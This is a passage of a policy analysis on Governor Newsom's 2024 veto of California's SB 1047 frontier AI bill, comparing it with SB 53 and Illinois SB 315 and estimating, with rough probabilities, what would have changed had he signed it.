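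The remark deserves some weight because he made it before the decision and it does not flatter him. But a governor who has decided on a veto also has reason to sound undecided, since both sides will keep courting him and the losers will feel that he listened. If an undecided governor had a 60% chance of saying something like this, and one who had decided on a veto had a 40% chance, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.5. The remark would then raise the chance that he was still undecided from 40% to 50%, provided traders had not already taken it into account.

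His explanation for the veto is less believable. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and that smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Supporters of the bill dismissed this at once, because its opponents had mostly complained about the burden on small developers. SB 53 supports their doubts, since it uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserves most of its duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom may have changed his mind about thresholds during the year, but if they had been his main objection in 2024, he would have had the same reason to veto SB 53.

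SB 53 left out the shutdown duty, the mandatory audits and most of the liability, so Newsom's real objection was more likely to these provisions. The Senate approved it by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), almost the same margin as for SB 1047, so the legislature would evidently pass either kind of bill. This suggests another alternative for 2024, in which Wiener removed the same provisions in August and Newsom signed what was left. That may have been as realistic as Newsom signing the actual bill, though he would not yet have had the expert report that SB 53 cites.

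Newsom signing SB 1047 therefore seems to have been a realistic possibility in early September but unlikely by the last week of the month. Messages between him and his staff would be much better evidence than his public statements.

### What the later laws restored

Three states now have laws on the most powerful AI models. California has SB 53, New York passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says that Illinois modelled its law largely on the other two. The table compares SB 1047 with SB 53 and the Illinois law, using the text of SB 53 in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) and summaries of the Illinois law from LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) and several law firms.

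| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not in the official summary |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Not in the official summary |
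| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The veto mainly delayed the requirement to publish safety plans, which makes this a mild case of contingency of timing. California laws normally take effect in the January after the governor signs them, so SB 1047 would have required plans from 2025, and SB 53 required them from 2026. The one-year delay may have made little difference, because the legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing such plans voluntarily.

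SB 53 also restored incident reporting, but in a weaker form. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) if the theft increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. Whistleblower protection also narrowed, from all employees and contractors to employees whose work concerns these risks.

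California did not get SB 1047's shutdown requirement or its ban on unreasonably risky releases. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety plans but sets no standard of care for those plans. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $100 million under SB 1047, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

Audits are the hardest provision to classify. Illinois will require them two years later than SB 1047 would have, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent in California or New York law. Newsom signed two more related bills in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for approving independent organisations that can assess AI systems, but developers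 do not have to use these organisations, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The leading developers operate nationwide, so the Illinois law may subject them to yearly audits anyway. The veto therefore probably delayed mandatory audits for these companies rather than preventing them, although Illinois auditors will check compliance with a less demanding law than SB 1047.

### If Newsom had signed

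Even if the governor had signed the bill, some of these provisions might not have been in force by October 2026, most likely because of amendments. The audits and the main penalties would not have begun until January 2026, which would have given the companies a full year to lobby for changes. They had already won several in 2024, and New York amended its RAISE Act. SB 813 shows how much a bill on this subject can change. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an early version would have protected developers of certified systems from civil lawsuits, but the final law does not.

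Companies might also have sued. The trade group NetChoice challenged a children's privacy law that Newsom had signed in 2022, arguing that it violated free speech. A similar argument might have worked against the duty to publish safety plans, but it would have been harder to use against the shutdown duty.

Congress could have overridden SB 1047 with a federal law, since the bill said it would not apply where it conflicted with federal law. SB 53 contains a similar clause, so a broad federal law would probably have displaced either one. A tougher California law might have led the companies to push harder for federal legislation, but there is little evidence about whether Congress would have agreed.

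Suppose that, if the bill had been signed, the shutdown duty would have had a 70% chance of escaping amendment, then a 90% chance of surviving in court and a 90% chance of escaping federal pre-emption. It would then have had about a 57% chance of being in force unchanged in October 2026. The chance that California would have no such duty by then was close to 100% after the veto, but would have been 43% after a signature. On these guesses, the probability of necessity is also about 57%, so the lack of a shutdown duty probably depended on the veto, but by a much smaller margin than the texts alone suggest.

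Other states might have copied SB 1047, as Illinois copied SB 53. They might also have found it too strict to copy, leaving California with a stronger law and the rest of the country with a weaker one. Illinois added mandatory audits even though California had dropped them, which shows that states do not always copy another state's law unchanged.

### What supporters and opponents expected

Many supporters of SB 1047 wrongly thought that the veto had ended any chance of regulation for some time. Transformer called the bill the only viable path in the near term. The blog Astral Codex Ten, drawing on anonymous supporters, mocked the expert group that Newsom announced on the day of the veto. But Newsom had promised to work on new legislation, and SB 53 cites the group's report.

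Other supporters warned the companies that the next bill would be harsher, because unions and critics of technology in general would help write it. So far the opposite has happened in California. The outcome has been closer to Ball's proposal to split SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as transparency, whistleblower protection and audits. The state has since passed laws on all three, though its audits are voluntary.

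OpenAI predicted a confusing patchwork of state laws and warned that businesses might leave California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as substantially harmonised, which counts against the prediction of a patchwork. But these laws are milder than SB 1047, and states might have found it harder to agree on stricter rules. Nobody can observe whether companies would have left, because the bill never took effect.

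Share prices are an indirect test of how much damage investors expected from the bill. thezvi, who supported it, found no substantial movement in the main AI stocks on 17 September or on the first trading day after the veto. This rules out only a very large effect. If investors had expected SB 1047 to cut Nvidia's value by 1%, a 26-percentage-point fall in the bill's chance of becoming law would have raised the share price by about 0.25%, too little to distinguish from ordinary daily movement.
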